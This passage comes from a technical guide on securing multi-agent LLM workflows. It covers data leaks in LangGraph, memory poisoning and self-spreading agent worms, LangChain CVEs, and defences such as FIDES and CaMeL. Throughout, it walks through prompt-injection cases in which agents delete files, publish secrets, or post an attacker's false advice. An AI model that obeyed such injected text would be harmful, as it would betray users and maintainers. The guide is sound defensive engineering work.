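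El Yagoubi and colleagues then moved the filtering to the internal channels. Their prototype removed fields that a channel wasn't permitted to carry, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The task success rate also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the shared data.

LangGraph developers can get some of this protection from input schemas. In *Handling sensitive data in LangGraph's shared State (Found an interesting paper)*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a user who writes as one of AgentLeak's builders recommends nested subgraphs that expose only part of the state to each agent. Another suggestion is to replace personal details with ID codes before they enter the state, and let only a few nodes look up the real values. One developer replied that they still relied mostly on system prompts to keep agents away from sensitive fields.

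Final answers can also hide a hijacking. In a run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for advice from a page about Python, and the page contained an instruction to delete a file. A subagent deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator asked a second subagent to verify the work, but that subagent fetched the same page and obeyed the same instruction. The final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion.

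The second subagent had correctly confirmed the page's headings and topics. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, a correct answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. Detecting the deletion requires someone or something to check a record of the tool calls.

### How memory carries failures into later sessions

A new session normally starts with a new context window, which should remove both hostile text and private data. Long-term memory can bring either back. Researchers call the attack memory poisoning when the hostile text enters through stored notes.

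Suppose a stranger files a bug report that includes an instruction for the triage agent to remember that the maintainers have approved all changes to the release script. If the agent saves this as a note, it may retrieve the note a week later while working on an unrelated issue. By then the bug report is no longer in the context window, so the false approval looks like something the agent learned from experience.

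A poisoning attack has to get its text stored and later get the agent to act on it. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), an attack called GhostWriter got its text stored in 98% of cases and led to harmful action in 60%. For another attack, MINJA, the rates were 95% and 70%. The survey warns against combining such figures into one rate because the studies used different agents and defences.

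Where a framework puts stored text in the prompt also matters. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes tests on three open-source frameworks that reload saved files into the prompt. Models followed hostile text more often when it appeared with the user's request than when it appeared in the system prompt.

Memory can spread the text to agents that never met the attacker. *When Child Inherits* (2026) writes m(a) for the memory that agent a can access and ε for the hostile text. An injection changes the memory as follows:

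m(a) ← m(a) ∪ {ε}

A subagent that inherits another agent's context also inherits any poisoned content in it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar route through shared memory, in which a system promotes one agent's poisoned private note to a shared store and another agent retrieves it. Someone who monitored only the messages between agents would miss the poisoned note.

*AgentWorm* demonstrated the most extreme case, text that copied itself from agent to agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Researchers ran an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework, in an isolated test environment. One message led an agent to write hostile text into its startup file, act on it after a restart and pass it to other agents.

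The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. In all 90 further tests, the attack's text survived five restarts. Warnings in the prompt reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command didn't remove the text from the startup file, so the agent could still pass it on, and could cause harm later if its permissions changed.

*AgentWorm* (2026) predicts that the attack would spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the test environment, where ordinary messages would compete for the model's attention. Spread also depends on the model. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a text designed to steal secrets failed to spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

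Private data also persists in shared memory. In AgentLeak, every run that leaked into shared memory also leaked through a message or the final answer, so memory didn't increase the number of leaking runs. But it makes the leak last longer. If a scheduling agent saves a diagnosis in notes that all users share, a later session for a different user can retrieve it. Software flaws in saved state can also expose such data.

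### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can't rely on a model to ignore hostile text, so some rules limit which capabilities an agent can have together in one scope. In June 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending them private data.

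Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, extends the idea from theft to other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval. The triage agent has every property on both lists:

| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | In the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processes untrustworthy inputs | `read_issue` |
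| Access to private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data | `read_file`, which can open `.env` |
| A way to send data out | Can change state or communicate externally | `post_comment`, and `write_file` under Meta's rule |

Blocking every route to `.env` and other secrets breaks the trifecta, because the agent then has no private data to publish. But malicious instructions in an issue could still lead it to damage the project with `write_file`. Willison's rule doesn't cover this because it is about data theft. Meta's rule covers changes of state, but it still permits an agent to read strangers' text and edit files unless the developer counts the repository as a sensitive system. An agent can therefore satisfy both rules and still be a confused deputy that uses its write access on an attacker's behalf.

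Meta's rule applies within a session, so an agent could read untrusted issues in one session and use private data and outgoing tools in the next. This is safe only if the second session starts without any context from the first. A poisoned note saved to memory would bring the untrusted content into the second session.

### Does splitting capabilities between agents satisfy the rules?

A developer might try to satisfy the rules by giving each capability to a different agent. Naik and colleagues' system shows what happens when such agents exchange free text, although they didn't design it to test either rule.

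| Agent | Capabilities from its own tools | What free text adds in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SQL agent | Reads untrusted content and private data | Nothing the attack needs |
| Orchestrator | Delegates to the other agents | The attacker's request and the private records |
| Notification agent | Sends data out | The attacker's request and the private records |

No agent has tools for all three capabilities in the trifecta, but the notification agent still combines them because one free-text message can carry both the private records and the instruction to send them. Splitting the tools between agents therefore did not remove the trifecta from the workflow. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks in these tests, but the split did not force it to.

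Human approval would help only if the reviewer could see where a request came from. The planted text presented the email as a security audit, so a reviewer who saw only the notification agent's request might have approved it.

The split works better when code restricts the messages between agents, for example to a fixed list of labels for GitHub issues. If a second agent, with access to private files, receives only one of five labels, the message can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. An attacker can still make the first agent choose the wrong label, but can't use the label to deliver an instruction to open `.env` or an address to send the file to. The second agent's other inputs, including its memory, need the same restriction.

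Some tasks require passing more than a fixed list of values between steps. An agent that writes a useful reply to a bug report needs details that such a list can't cover, and those details may include hostile text. The developer then has to either treat the receiving agent as exposed to untrusted content and limit its tools accordingly, or use labels that follow the text through the workflow so that code can check them before the agent acts.

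## By what routes does information leave its declared scope?

A LangGraph developer's schemas control which parts of the state each node receives and what a caller gets back at the end, but they don't control every copy of the data. LangGraph can also stream the state to whoever is watching the run, save it in a database and record it in a trace. Bugs in the framework have opened further routes, and a node's code can use files and network connections that LangGraph doesn't manage.

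### Streams include private keys

Applications often stream a run's output so that users can watch its progress. Streaming the full state also emits private keys, according to a proposed change to LangGraph's documentation (pull request 4219). LangChain confirms in its guide to graphs that input and output schemas constrain what `invoke`, the ordinary way to run a graph, accepts and returns, but "do not hide channels from streaming by default".

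In the three-node graph described earlier, `node_1` writes a key called `private_data`, and only `node_2` reads it. A caller who uses `invoke` gets only the public key, `a`, but streaming the same run may also return `private_data`, depending on the mode. The first two columns below summarise the modes in LangChain's *Streaming*, and the third applies them to this graph.

| Mode | What LangGraph emits | Does `private_data` appear? |
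|---|---|---|
| `values` | The full state after each step | In every snapshot from `node_1` onwards |
| `updates` | Each node's name and the keys it returned | Once, when `node_1` finishes |
| `checkpoints` | Each saved state | From `node_1` onwards |
| `tasks` | The start and finish of each node, with results and errors | In the result of `node_1` |
| `debug` | Everything in `checkpoints` and `tasks`, with extra metadata | Yes |
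| `messages` | Tokens from model calls anywhere in the graph | Only if a model repeats it |
| `custom` | Whatever the developer's code sends | Only if that code sends it |

This is a problem when an application forwards the whole stream to a browser. The page might display only `a`, but anyone can open the browser's developer tools and read everything else that arrived.

The `output_keys` setting restricts which keys LangGraph streams. In an older reference, LangChain gives its default as all channels except context channels, which hold resources such as a network client. The developer could limit the stream to the public key like this:

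`graph.stream(inputs, stream_mode="values", output_keys=["a"])`

Because this setting lists permitted keys, a new state key stays out of the stream until a developer adds it to the list. But the setting selects only state keys, so it doesn't filter the model tokens in `messages` mode.

LangChain provides a `nostream` tag for those tokens. In its example, one model writes a brief reply and a second, tagged model writes private notes, which its node saves in the state under `notes`. The tag keeps the notes' tokens out of the `messages` stream, but a client that streams `values` or `updates` would still get the notes from the state.

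The tag may not cover everything in `messages` mode either. According to LangChain's *main*, a reference page for LangGraph's execution engine, the code behind that mode collects messages from both node outputs and model calls. If a tagged model's reply goes into the state as a message, the developer should test whether the client receives it.

LangChain now recommends a newer streaming interface for most applications. An application can use it to show the user a subagent's intermediate work, which the main agent's model never receives. LangChain's *Event streaming* describes several views of one run. `stream.output` gives the final output, `stream.values` gives full state snapshots, and `stream.subgraphs` shows graphs running inside the main one, including a named subagent that the main agent started through a tool. The `stream.subgraphs` view includes each model's text, its tool calls,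 and any reasoning that the interface exposes.

A developer can write a transformer, which is code that inspects each event and can suppress it or build a new view from it. In a public application, forwarding a view with only the fields the page needs is safer than filtering out known secrets, because a filter will miss secrets the developer didn't anticipate.

### Checkpoints keep old copies

A checkpointer keeps its copies of the graph's state after the run ends. With one attached, the three-node graph would produce five checkpoints. By default, the last three would contain `private_data`, although only `node_2` was supposed to read it. LangGraph also saves each node's output separately as soon as the node finishes, so that a failure in one parallel node doesn't force the others to run again. The database would therefore hold a fourth copy of the value `node_1` returned.

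Code that has the checkpointer and a thread's ID can call `get_state` for the latest checkpoint or `get_state_history` for all of them. Nodes' input types don't limit what these calls return. Knowing a thread's ID should not count as permission to read the thread. LangChain's example uses the ID "1", which would be easy to guess in a real product. A web application that accepts a thread ID from the browser has to check that the thread belongs to the signed-in user.

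Saved history can also bring deleted text back into scope. LangGraph lets developers resume a run from an earlier checkpoint, a feature LangChain calls time travel. Suppose a maintainer finds a customer's password in an issue and removes it from the state. If someone then resumes the run from a checkpoint saved before the removal, later nodes can receive the password again.

To remove the password from the database, the developer has to delete the thread or prune its history, which not every checkpointer supports. Pruning is riskier with `DeltaChannel`, a beta feature that saves only the changes to a growing value such as the message list. LangGraph rebuilds the current list by replaying the saved changes, so deleting the row that contains the password could damage later checkpoints that depend on it. One of LangChain's suggestions is to save a complete copy of the current value before deleting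 the earlier rows.

Developers can reduce the number of copies with the `durability` setting. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves the state only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a human. If the last node overwrites `private_data` with an empty value, the original should never reach the database unless the run fails or pauses before the overwrite. However, a run in this mode can't recover if the process crashes partway through.

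LangGraph can encrypt all the state that a checkpointer saves, which protects it from readers outside the application, such as someone who copies the database file. It does this automatically on LangSmith, LangChain's hosted platform, if the developer supplies a key. But the application decrypts the state whenever it loads a checkpoint, so encryption doesn't limit what the application's own nodes can read.

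### Why credentials belong in runtime context

A credential in the state would end up in all these copies. In *How to send sensitive data like auth tokens across nodes*, a developer posting as ninja18 asked on LangChain's forum how to avoid this. One node had to call an outside service with the user's token, but the token had to stay out of checkpoints.

The reply recommended runtime context for secrets and warned against the state and the run's configuration, because checkpoints include both. The warning about configuration is useful because a developer might reasonably assume that a setting the model can't see is a safe place for them.

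The application supplies runtime context for each run, and LangGraph doesn't save it. When a run resumes after waiting a day for human approval, the application has to supply the context again, including any token it contained. This is a good time to check that the user still has permission and to replace an expired token.

`UntrackedValue`, suggested in another reply, is a channel whose value LangGraph doesn't save. As noted there, the value wouldn't last from one run to the next or through a pause for human input. It is also part of the state during the run, so runtime context is the clearer choice for a token.

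The token stays out of the database only if no code copies it there. For example, the outside service may reject a request and return an error message that quotes the request's headers, including the token. If the node adds that message to the state, LangGraph saves the token to the database along with it.

Tasks are a less obvious route. When a node runs an operation as a task, LangGraph saves the result so that a resumed run can skip the finished work. If the task logs in to a service and returns an access token, the checkpointer saves that token even if the node never puts it in the state. LangGraph's optional cache for node and task results creates a similar risk. In both cases, a developer can avoid saving the token by keeping the login outside the task or cached node and saving only the data fetched with the token.

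### Traces and shared files

A trace is a record of a run's steps that developers use to find faults. LangGraph wraps each node's function so that tools such as LangSmith can trace it. Traces commonly include each step's inputs and outputs, so one trace can combine information the developer had separated. In the three-node example, a trace could show `private_data` going into `node_2` and `a` going into `node_3`, although neither node received both.

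Colleagues who have no access to the customer database may read the trace, as may an outside company that stores it. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents leaked information into system logs more often than into tool inputs, which suggests that this route needs attention. Any redaction has to run before the application sends the trace.

Files bypass the schemas more simply. Suppose `node_1` writes the full issue text to a temporary file for debugging. LangGraph doesn't pass `node_3` a reference to the file, but the model in `node_3` can still find the text if it has a tool that lists and opens files in that folder. To keep the nodes separate, a developer has to give each node its own folder and restrict the tool to that folder.

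### Flaws in LangChain and LangGraph

In the cases above, the software works as designed. Four known flaws opened routes that LangChain didn't intend. Each has a number in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. In each case, the framework treated data as part of a database command, an object to rebuild or a path to a file.

**CVE-2025-64439** was a flaw in how LangGraph loads checkpoints. LangGraph saves state by serializing it, which means converting Python objects into bytes, and loads it by reversing the process. According to *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, LangGraph's default serializer could run an attacker's code while loading certain data. The flaw affected versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0, and OSV lists its severity as 7.4 out of 10.

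LangGraph's serializer normally used a format called msgpack. It could switch to a JSON format when msgpack failed, according to *CVE-2025-64439* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The vulnerability was in how LangGraph loaded data saved in that JSON format. GitLab reports in its advisory database that version 3.0 fixes this by refusing to rebuild custom objects from such data. Applications deployed with `langgraph-api` 0.5 or later are also safe.

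An attacker would have to influence what the application saves, and the triage agent routinely saves text from strangers. The issue text should have been, at most, data that nodes could read. But code running inside LangGraph's process could reach anything the process could, including a token in runtime context, and could use the process's authority. Keeping the token out of the state would therefore not have protected it.

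Even with the fix, loading a checkpoint can be unsafe if a developer turns on `pickle_fallback`, a LangGraph option for objects that its default format can't handle, such as some data tables. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and loading malicious pickle data can run code. The developer therefore has to trust everyone who can write to the checkpoint database.

**CVE-2025-67644** allowed SQL injection, the older attack that David C contrasted with prompt injection. The flaw was in the checkpointer for SQLite databases. Developers can search checkpoints with a filter, which has a key (such as `source`) and a value (such as `update`).

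According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), the official record of the flaw, the checkpointer inserted filter keys into the database command without validating them. An application was at risk only if it accepted filter keys, not just values, from untrusted users.

The flaw could let an attacker change a search so that it returned other people's checkpoints. This threatened the separation between threads, which developers use to keep users' conversations separate. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) rates the severity at 7.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality. MITRE's record listed no known exploitation in December 2025.

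Version 3.0.1 of the SQLite checkpointer fixes the flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its entry, *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), on 10 December, five weeks after the serializer flaw became public. A team that moved all its checkpoint packages to version 3.0.0 in November would have fixed the serializer flaw but not this one.

CVE-2025-68664 was a serialization injection flaw in `langchain-core`, the package that contains LangChain's basic components. LangChain marks its own objects when it saves them. Data from a user or a model could imitate this mark, and LangChain would later load that data as one of its own objects. Under some settings, this could expose secrets from the process's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. The flaw broke the limit on what the code could reach, because text in a model's reply could expose secrets that the developer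 had never put in the prompt or the state.

CVE-2026-34070 was a path traversal flaw in older `langchain-core` functions that load prompts from files. If an application let outsiders influence a prompt's configuration, they might be able to supply a path that leads outside the intended folder and read other files on the computer. This was another failure to limit which files the code could read, and the remedy is the same kind of path check that the triage agent's `read_file` tool needs.

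LangChain has released fixes for both `langchain-core` flaws. The core package, the checkpoint package and each database's checkpointer have separate version numbers, so updating one doesn't necessarily update the others. A team has to follow the security advisories for every package it installs.

### Channels the framework doesn't know about

A schema limits only the data that passes through it. LangGraph filters the state before passing it to a node's function, but the function is ordinary Python. If all the nodes run in one process, any of them can read that process's environment variables and shared memory, open its files and use its network connections, regardless of the node's input type.

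Agents could communicate through such routes even if the developer gave each one its own prompt and message history. Suppose two triage agents work on different issues, but their tools can read and write the same log. One agent could write about its issue in the log, and the other could read that entry while checking for errors. No schema would apply, because the text would never enter the state.

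Carefully chosen starting prompts wouldn't isolate these two agents, because the agents could still exchange information after they started. Filtering text from outsiders might not be enough either, since an agent could write to the log without an outsider telling it to. In a system like this, "isolated" has to describe what each agent can connect to as well as what its model reads at the start.

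### What process and network isolation add

An operating system can enforce limits on a program whether or not the program cooperates. A developer can use this by running a step in a separate process with fewer permissions, and can then restrict the process's network connections too. Each measure closes some routes and leaves others open:

| Measure | What it can block | What can still get through |
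|---|---|---|
| A separate process under its own user account | Other processes' memory, and files that the account may not open | Files and services that both accounts can use |
| A container or virtual machine | Most of the host computer's files and programs | Shared folders and permitted network connections |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Connections to any other address | Data sent to a permitted address |
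| A separate service that holds the credentials | Direct access to the token | Any request that the service accepts |

Containers on one computer usually share its kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a hostile program escape from its container. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which is one reason to prefer a virtual machine for a step that may run an attacker's code.

For the triage agent, the developer could combine these measures by running the classifier, which reads strangers' issues, in its own virtual machine with no GitHub token, shared folder or copy of `.env`. Network rules would let the virtual machine reach only a small service that forwards requests to the model and returns the text of the current issue. The classifier would send back a label, and the main program would check it against a fixed list before saving it in the state.

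An attacker who took complete control of the classifier in this design could choose the wrong label, but would have no token to steal and no way to edit the project. The stranger's text would also stay out of the main program's checkpoints, because only the label enters the state. This matters because flaws such as CVE-2025-64439 let an attacker run code in whichever process loads the checkpoint. If the main program saved the whole issue and later loaded it through a vulnerable serializer, the attacker's code could run there and reach the GitHub token, even if the classifier were well isolated.

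Two agents with no direct connection can still exchange messages through a service that both can write to and read from, even if the service exists for another purpose. To isolate agents, the developer therefore has to check where each one can write and which others can read from there. Giving each agent its own storage and its own narrow connection to outside services removes many of these routes. Logging the connections helps the developer find routes they missed in the design.

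The reply agent has to publish comments on GitHub to be useful, so the network rules must let those comments through. An ordinary firewall checks that the connection goes to an approved address, but not whether the text came from the project's public source code or from `.env`.

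## How can a framework enforce rules on where information flows?

Information-flow control records where data came from, which a firewall doesn't do. Code labels data as it enters the workflow, carries the labels through each step, and checks them at every sink, meaning a tool or output where data takes effect or leaves the system. An injected instruction may still fool the model, but the resulting request must pass a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

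Another group of designs fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. The best-known research systems, FIDES and CaMeL, combine both ideas to different degrees.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two labels on each piece of data:

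- The integrity label records how far the data can be trusted, with trusted ⊑ untrusted.
- The confidentiality label records who may receive it, with public ⊑ private.

Public data may go anywhere private data may go, but not the reverse. Trusted data may mix with untrusted data, but the mixture is untrusted.

Combined data takes the more restrictive label on each axis. If the triage agent's model has read a stranger's issue and a private configuration file, the calculation is:

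(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

The result is more restricted than either input, because text based on both could contain the file's secrets and be shaped by the stranger's instructions.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, since only someone allowed to read both sources should read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first.

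A framework can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced a model's reply, so it normally gives the reply the join of the labels on everything in the context window, which is a label that carries all of their restrictions. Once the model has read a private file, even a comment that only thanks the reporter gets the label "private". This leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block harmless actions.

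### Two rules for sinks

Labels have no effect until a sink checks them. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for doing so:

- Under the integrity rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted.
- Under the confidentiality rule, a tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the rule requires R ⊆ S.

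The confidentiality rule limits what an attack can reveal, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because untrusted text can still cause a call that sends only permitted data. The integrity rule prevents untrusted text from causing the call, but lets a user share private data on purpose.

Microsoft combines them in a sample policy for posting to a chat channel. If the agent's context is trusted, it may post, because the policy assumes the user intended to share the data. If the context is untrusted, the agent may still post if every channel member is allowed to read the message. Otherwise the framework asks a person to approve the message and names the people who would gain access. This policy needs fewer approvals than asking before every message.

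### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

Costa and colleagues call their design FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). In May 2026, Microsoft released a version of it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, initially for Python only. This version adds a third confidentiality level, `user_identity`, for personal data and credentials.

Two pieces of middleware do the routine work. One tracks labels as tools return results, and maintains a context label, which is the join of everything the model has read so far in the run. The other runs before each tool call and compares the context label with the rule that the developer has set for that tool. For the triage agent, Microsoft uses these settings:

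| Tool | Label on its result | Rule for calling it |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, and public if the repository is public | May run in an untrusted context |
| `read_file` | Trusted and private | No specific rule |
| `write_file` | – | Refuses an untrusted context |
| `post_comment` | – | Refuses a context above public |

The developer can set FIDES to block a forbidden call or to require a person's approval for it. FIDES also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a team can look for false alarms before turning on enforcement.

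Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of how FIDES treats a tool that a developer forgot to label. Microsoft wrote in the May announcement that FIDES treats such a tool as trusted and public, and asked readers whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation lists the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. The documentation is probably more recent, because it describes as finished a change that the announcement only proposed, so the current default is probably untrusted and public.

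The documentation isn't fully consistent either. It also states that a tool without a declared label takes the combined label of its inputs, so a web page could be labelled trusted if the agent fetched it using a trusted address. Labelling every data source explicitly avoids this problem.

Even the newer default is strict only about integrity, not confidentiality. If the developer forgot to label `read_file`, FIDES would treat the contents of `.env` as public, and the confidentiality rule on `post_comment` would allow the agent to post them.

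### The malicious issue with hiding off

FIDES can hide untrusted results from the main model, but its checks also work with hiding turned off. Microsoft traces the attack in that setting, where the main model reads the whole issue, including the instruction to publish `.env`. The context starts as trusted and public because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request.

| Call | Label of the result | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
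|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| `read_file(".env")` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| `post_comment` with the secrets | – | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because the context is private |

If the issue had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, FIDES would have blocked `write_file` because the context was untrusted after the first call.

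The model followed the attacker's instruction as far as it could, but the secrets didn't reach the public page. They did enter the context window, so they may end up in a trace or a checkpoint. A path check inside `read_file` would have kept them out of both, so FIDES doesn't replace that check.

Microsoft's configuration turns a blocked call into a request for human approval that names the tool and the label that triggered the block. A maintainer who approves the request without reading it carefully will publish the secrets. A developer who needs the rule to hold whatever the maintainer decides should block the call outright.

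### A false but public comment

Now suppose the hidden instruction instead tells the agent to reply that the maintainers have confirmed the bug and that users should download a repaired version from the attacker's website. The agent doesn't need `.env` for this, so its context after `read_issue` is untrusted but still public. Because `post_comment` accepts any public context, the false advice appears under the project's name.

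A cap on confidentiality can't prevent this because no confidential data is involved. In the announcement, Microsoft says FIDES refuses `post_comment` whenever untrusted content is in scope, but the accompanying code sets only the confidentiality cap. To get that behaviour, a developer would have to add the integrity rule that `write_file` already has. With hiding off, that rule would also require approval before the agent could reply to honest bug reports, because every issue is untrusted.

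### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

By default, when a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it from the main model by putting it in a separate store and giving the model a reference such as `var_abc123`. The main model can call a quarantined model to summarise or classify the text. The quarantined model has no tools and receives only a prompt and the stored text. Its answer is also untrusted and goes into the store. The main model can open a stored value, but this makes its context untrusted.

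The same attack then proceeds differently:

| Call | What the main model reads | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | A reference to the issue | Trusted, public |
| `quarantined_llm`, to summarise the issue | A reference to the summary | Trusted, public |
| `inspect_variable`, if the main model opens the summary | The summary | Untrusted, public |

These context labels follow the algorithm in the paper by Costa and colleagues, in which hiding a result leaves the label unchanged. Microsoft doesn't document what the label is after a result is hidden, so developers should test this before relying on it.

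After the first two calls, FIDES has nothing to block. The main model hasn't read the instruction, so the instruction can't make it request `.env`. The quarantined model might follow the instruction and write a call to `read_file`, but that call is only text in the store, and no code runs it. If the main model opens a summary that repeats the instruction, the attack can continue as it did with hiding off. FIDES would then block a call to `write_file` immediately, and would block `post_comment` once the agent had read `.env`.

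The released version hides only untrusted results. Microsoft labels the contents of `.env` as trusted, so if the main model opens the file for some other reason, it reads the secrets directly and the context becomes private.

Hiding doesn't rule out the false comment either. In the paper's version, the main model can pass a stored value to a tool without reading it, and a policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message. This is useful for sending someone a summary of their email. But the triage agent could also publish a summary that the attacker had influenced, unless the policy also required the comment body to be trusted.

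### Letting through a small answer

The main model can do some tasks without reading the hidden data. To forward three emails, it can pass a reference to them from the tool that reads email to the tool that sends it. Other tasks depend on the content. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, something has to read the email to check.

Costa and colleagues let the main model ask the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The type becomes part of the label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

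yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text, because an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. The agent then asks the quarantined model for the date and participants and passes them to the calendar tool without the main model reading them.

Relaxing a label in this way requires considering the source's authority as well as the size of its answer. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft has approval for external release. The answer is only one bit, but it determines whether a confidential document leaves the organisation, so the source should have the right to approve the release.

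### Labels across separate tools

An agent often gets its data from tools that another company runs, and the framework may lack the information to label their results. Microsoft addresses this by sending labels with tool calls and results through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The labels go in a field that MCP messages have for extra metadata, and software that doesn't recognise them can ignore them.

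GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for tracking these labels. Together, the two tools can stop an attack in which someone posts an issue in a public repository telling the agent to copy text from a private one. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private text, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy prevents it from posting publicly.

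This labelling assumes that everything in a private repository is trustworthy. If an employee pasted a hostile bug report into one, the text would carry a trusted label, and the policy would apply its rules for trusted text.

### CaMeL fixes the program first

Hidden variables come from the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but doesn't read untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers and inserts the real values when the privileged model passes a reference to a tool.

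Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this further with CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete Python program for the task before any model reads untrusted data. For a request to reply to issue 214 with a summary, the program might be:

```python
issue = read_issue(214)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this bug report", issue)
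post_comment(214, summary)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. It records which values each new value depends on and checks the developer's policies before each tool call. The hidden instruction to open `.env` doesn't affect the sequence of calls, because the program doesn't call `read_file` and the quarantined model can't change the program.

In FIDES, by contrast, the main model chooses each call after seeing the previous result or a reference to it, which is more flexible when the agent has to react to what it finds. CaMeL's planner has to allow for the possibilities in advance, and it needs the format of each tool's result so that it can write code to read it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before agents could complete a reasonable number of tasks, as CaMeL's creators had done.

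According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can't add a call to a fixed program, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model reads private notes and copies them into a reply, and the program sends the reply as planned. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch this by checking where the reply's contents came from and who will receive them.

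The planner's program also has to be specific. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file by choosing among all the tools. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool calls without changing the program.

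### What goes wrong between agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when an orchestrator calls other agents, each running CaMeL separately. In their test, a user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. One agent could query the database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

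The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs, because their privileged models never read the database's contents. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and wrote a program that sent the email as well as the Slack message.

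Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They also prove that in any tree of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change another agent's program. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool, which is an ordinary request.

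Running CaMeL in each agent still helps. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to the system from OMNI-LEAK, the attack failed in all five trials because text in the public table could no longer make the database agent open the private table.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The other contains values from tools, which the receiving program can use but the privileged model can't read. In the job-applicant example, the instruction would be to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and the summary would travel separately as data.

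The interpreter enforces the division by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the labels attached to data that passes between agents, so a policy can still apply to that data later. Deep Agents has no such check on the task description that a main model writes for an isolated subagent.

### Removing the prompt after it has done its work

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption doesn't hold for a public chatbot, or for a user who pastes in text from a hostile website. For such cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a simpler measure called context minimization, in which the application removes text from the context window once the model no longer needs it.

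In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into offering a large discount. The model first converts the request into a database query for current offers. The code then removes the customer's message from the prompt, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone, so the instruction about the discount can't affect the wording of the reply.

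The customer's message still influenced the query, so the code must restrict which queries the model can make. The query results must also contain no hostile text. As with any trimmed text, the model must have no tool that can fetch the message again. Context minimization therefore works best for a short, fixed sequence of steps. It needs no labels, but unlike FIDES and CaMeL, it can't track data through a long workflow.

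### What each design guarantees

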